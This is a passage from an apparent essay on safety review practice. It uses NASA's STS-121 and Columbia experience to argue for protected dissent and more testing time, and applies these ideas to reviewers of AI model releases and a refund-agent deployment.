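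Protected dissent means that people can object without damaging their careers. It is the main remedy for silence, and the other protections depend on it because an objection must be made before anyone can appeal or overrule it. At the briefing on STS-121, Hale recalled that before the Columbia accident, people would admit in the hallway after a review that they hadn't understood why it was safe to fly. By 2006 they were raising those questions in the meeting. But O'Connor and Scolese, who objected to launching STS-121, were among the most senior people at NASA, and a junior engineer needs the protection more. At an AI company, that protection would include ensuring that a reviewer's objections don't reduce their raise.

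Most of these protections make findings more likely to hold, so they help embedded reviewers the most. In the model, if the protections raised the share of embedded reviewers' findings that hold near a deadline from 40 to 60 percent, those reviewers would stop 48 percent of flawed releases, slightly more than independent reviewers would.

Independent reviewers mainly need more time to find flaws. Anthropic plans to experiment with a two-week wait before it uses frontier models to train future ones. A company buying a refund agent could do something similar on a smaller scale by reserving ten days for testing, starting when the payment code arrives. If the code is six days late, the launch also moves back six days.
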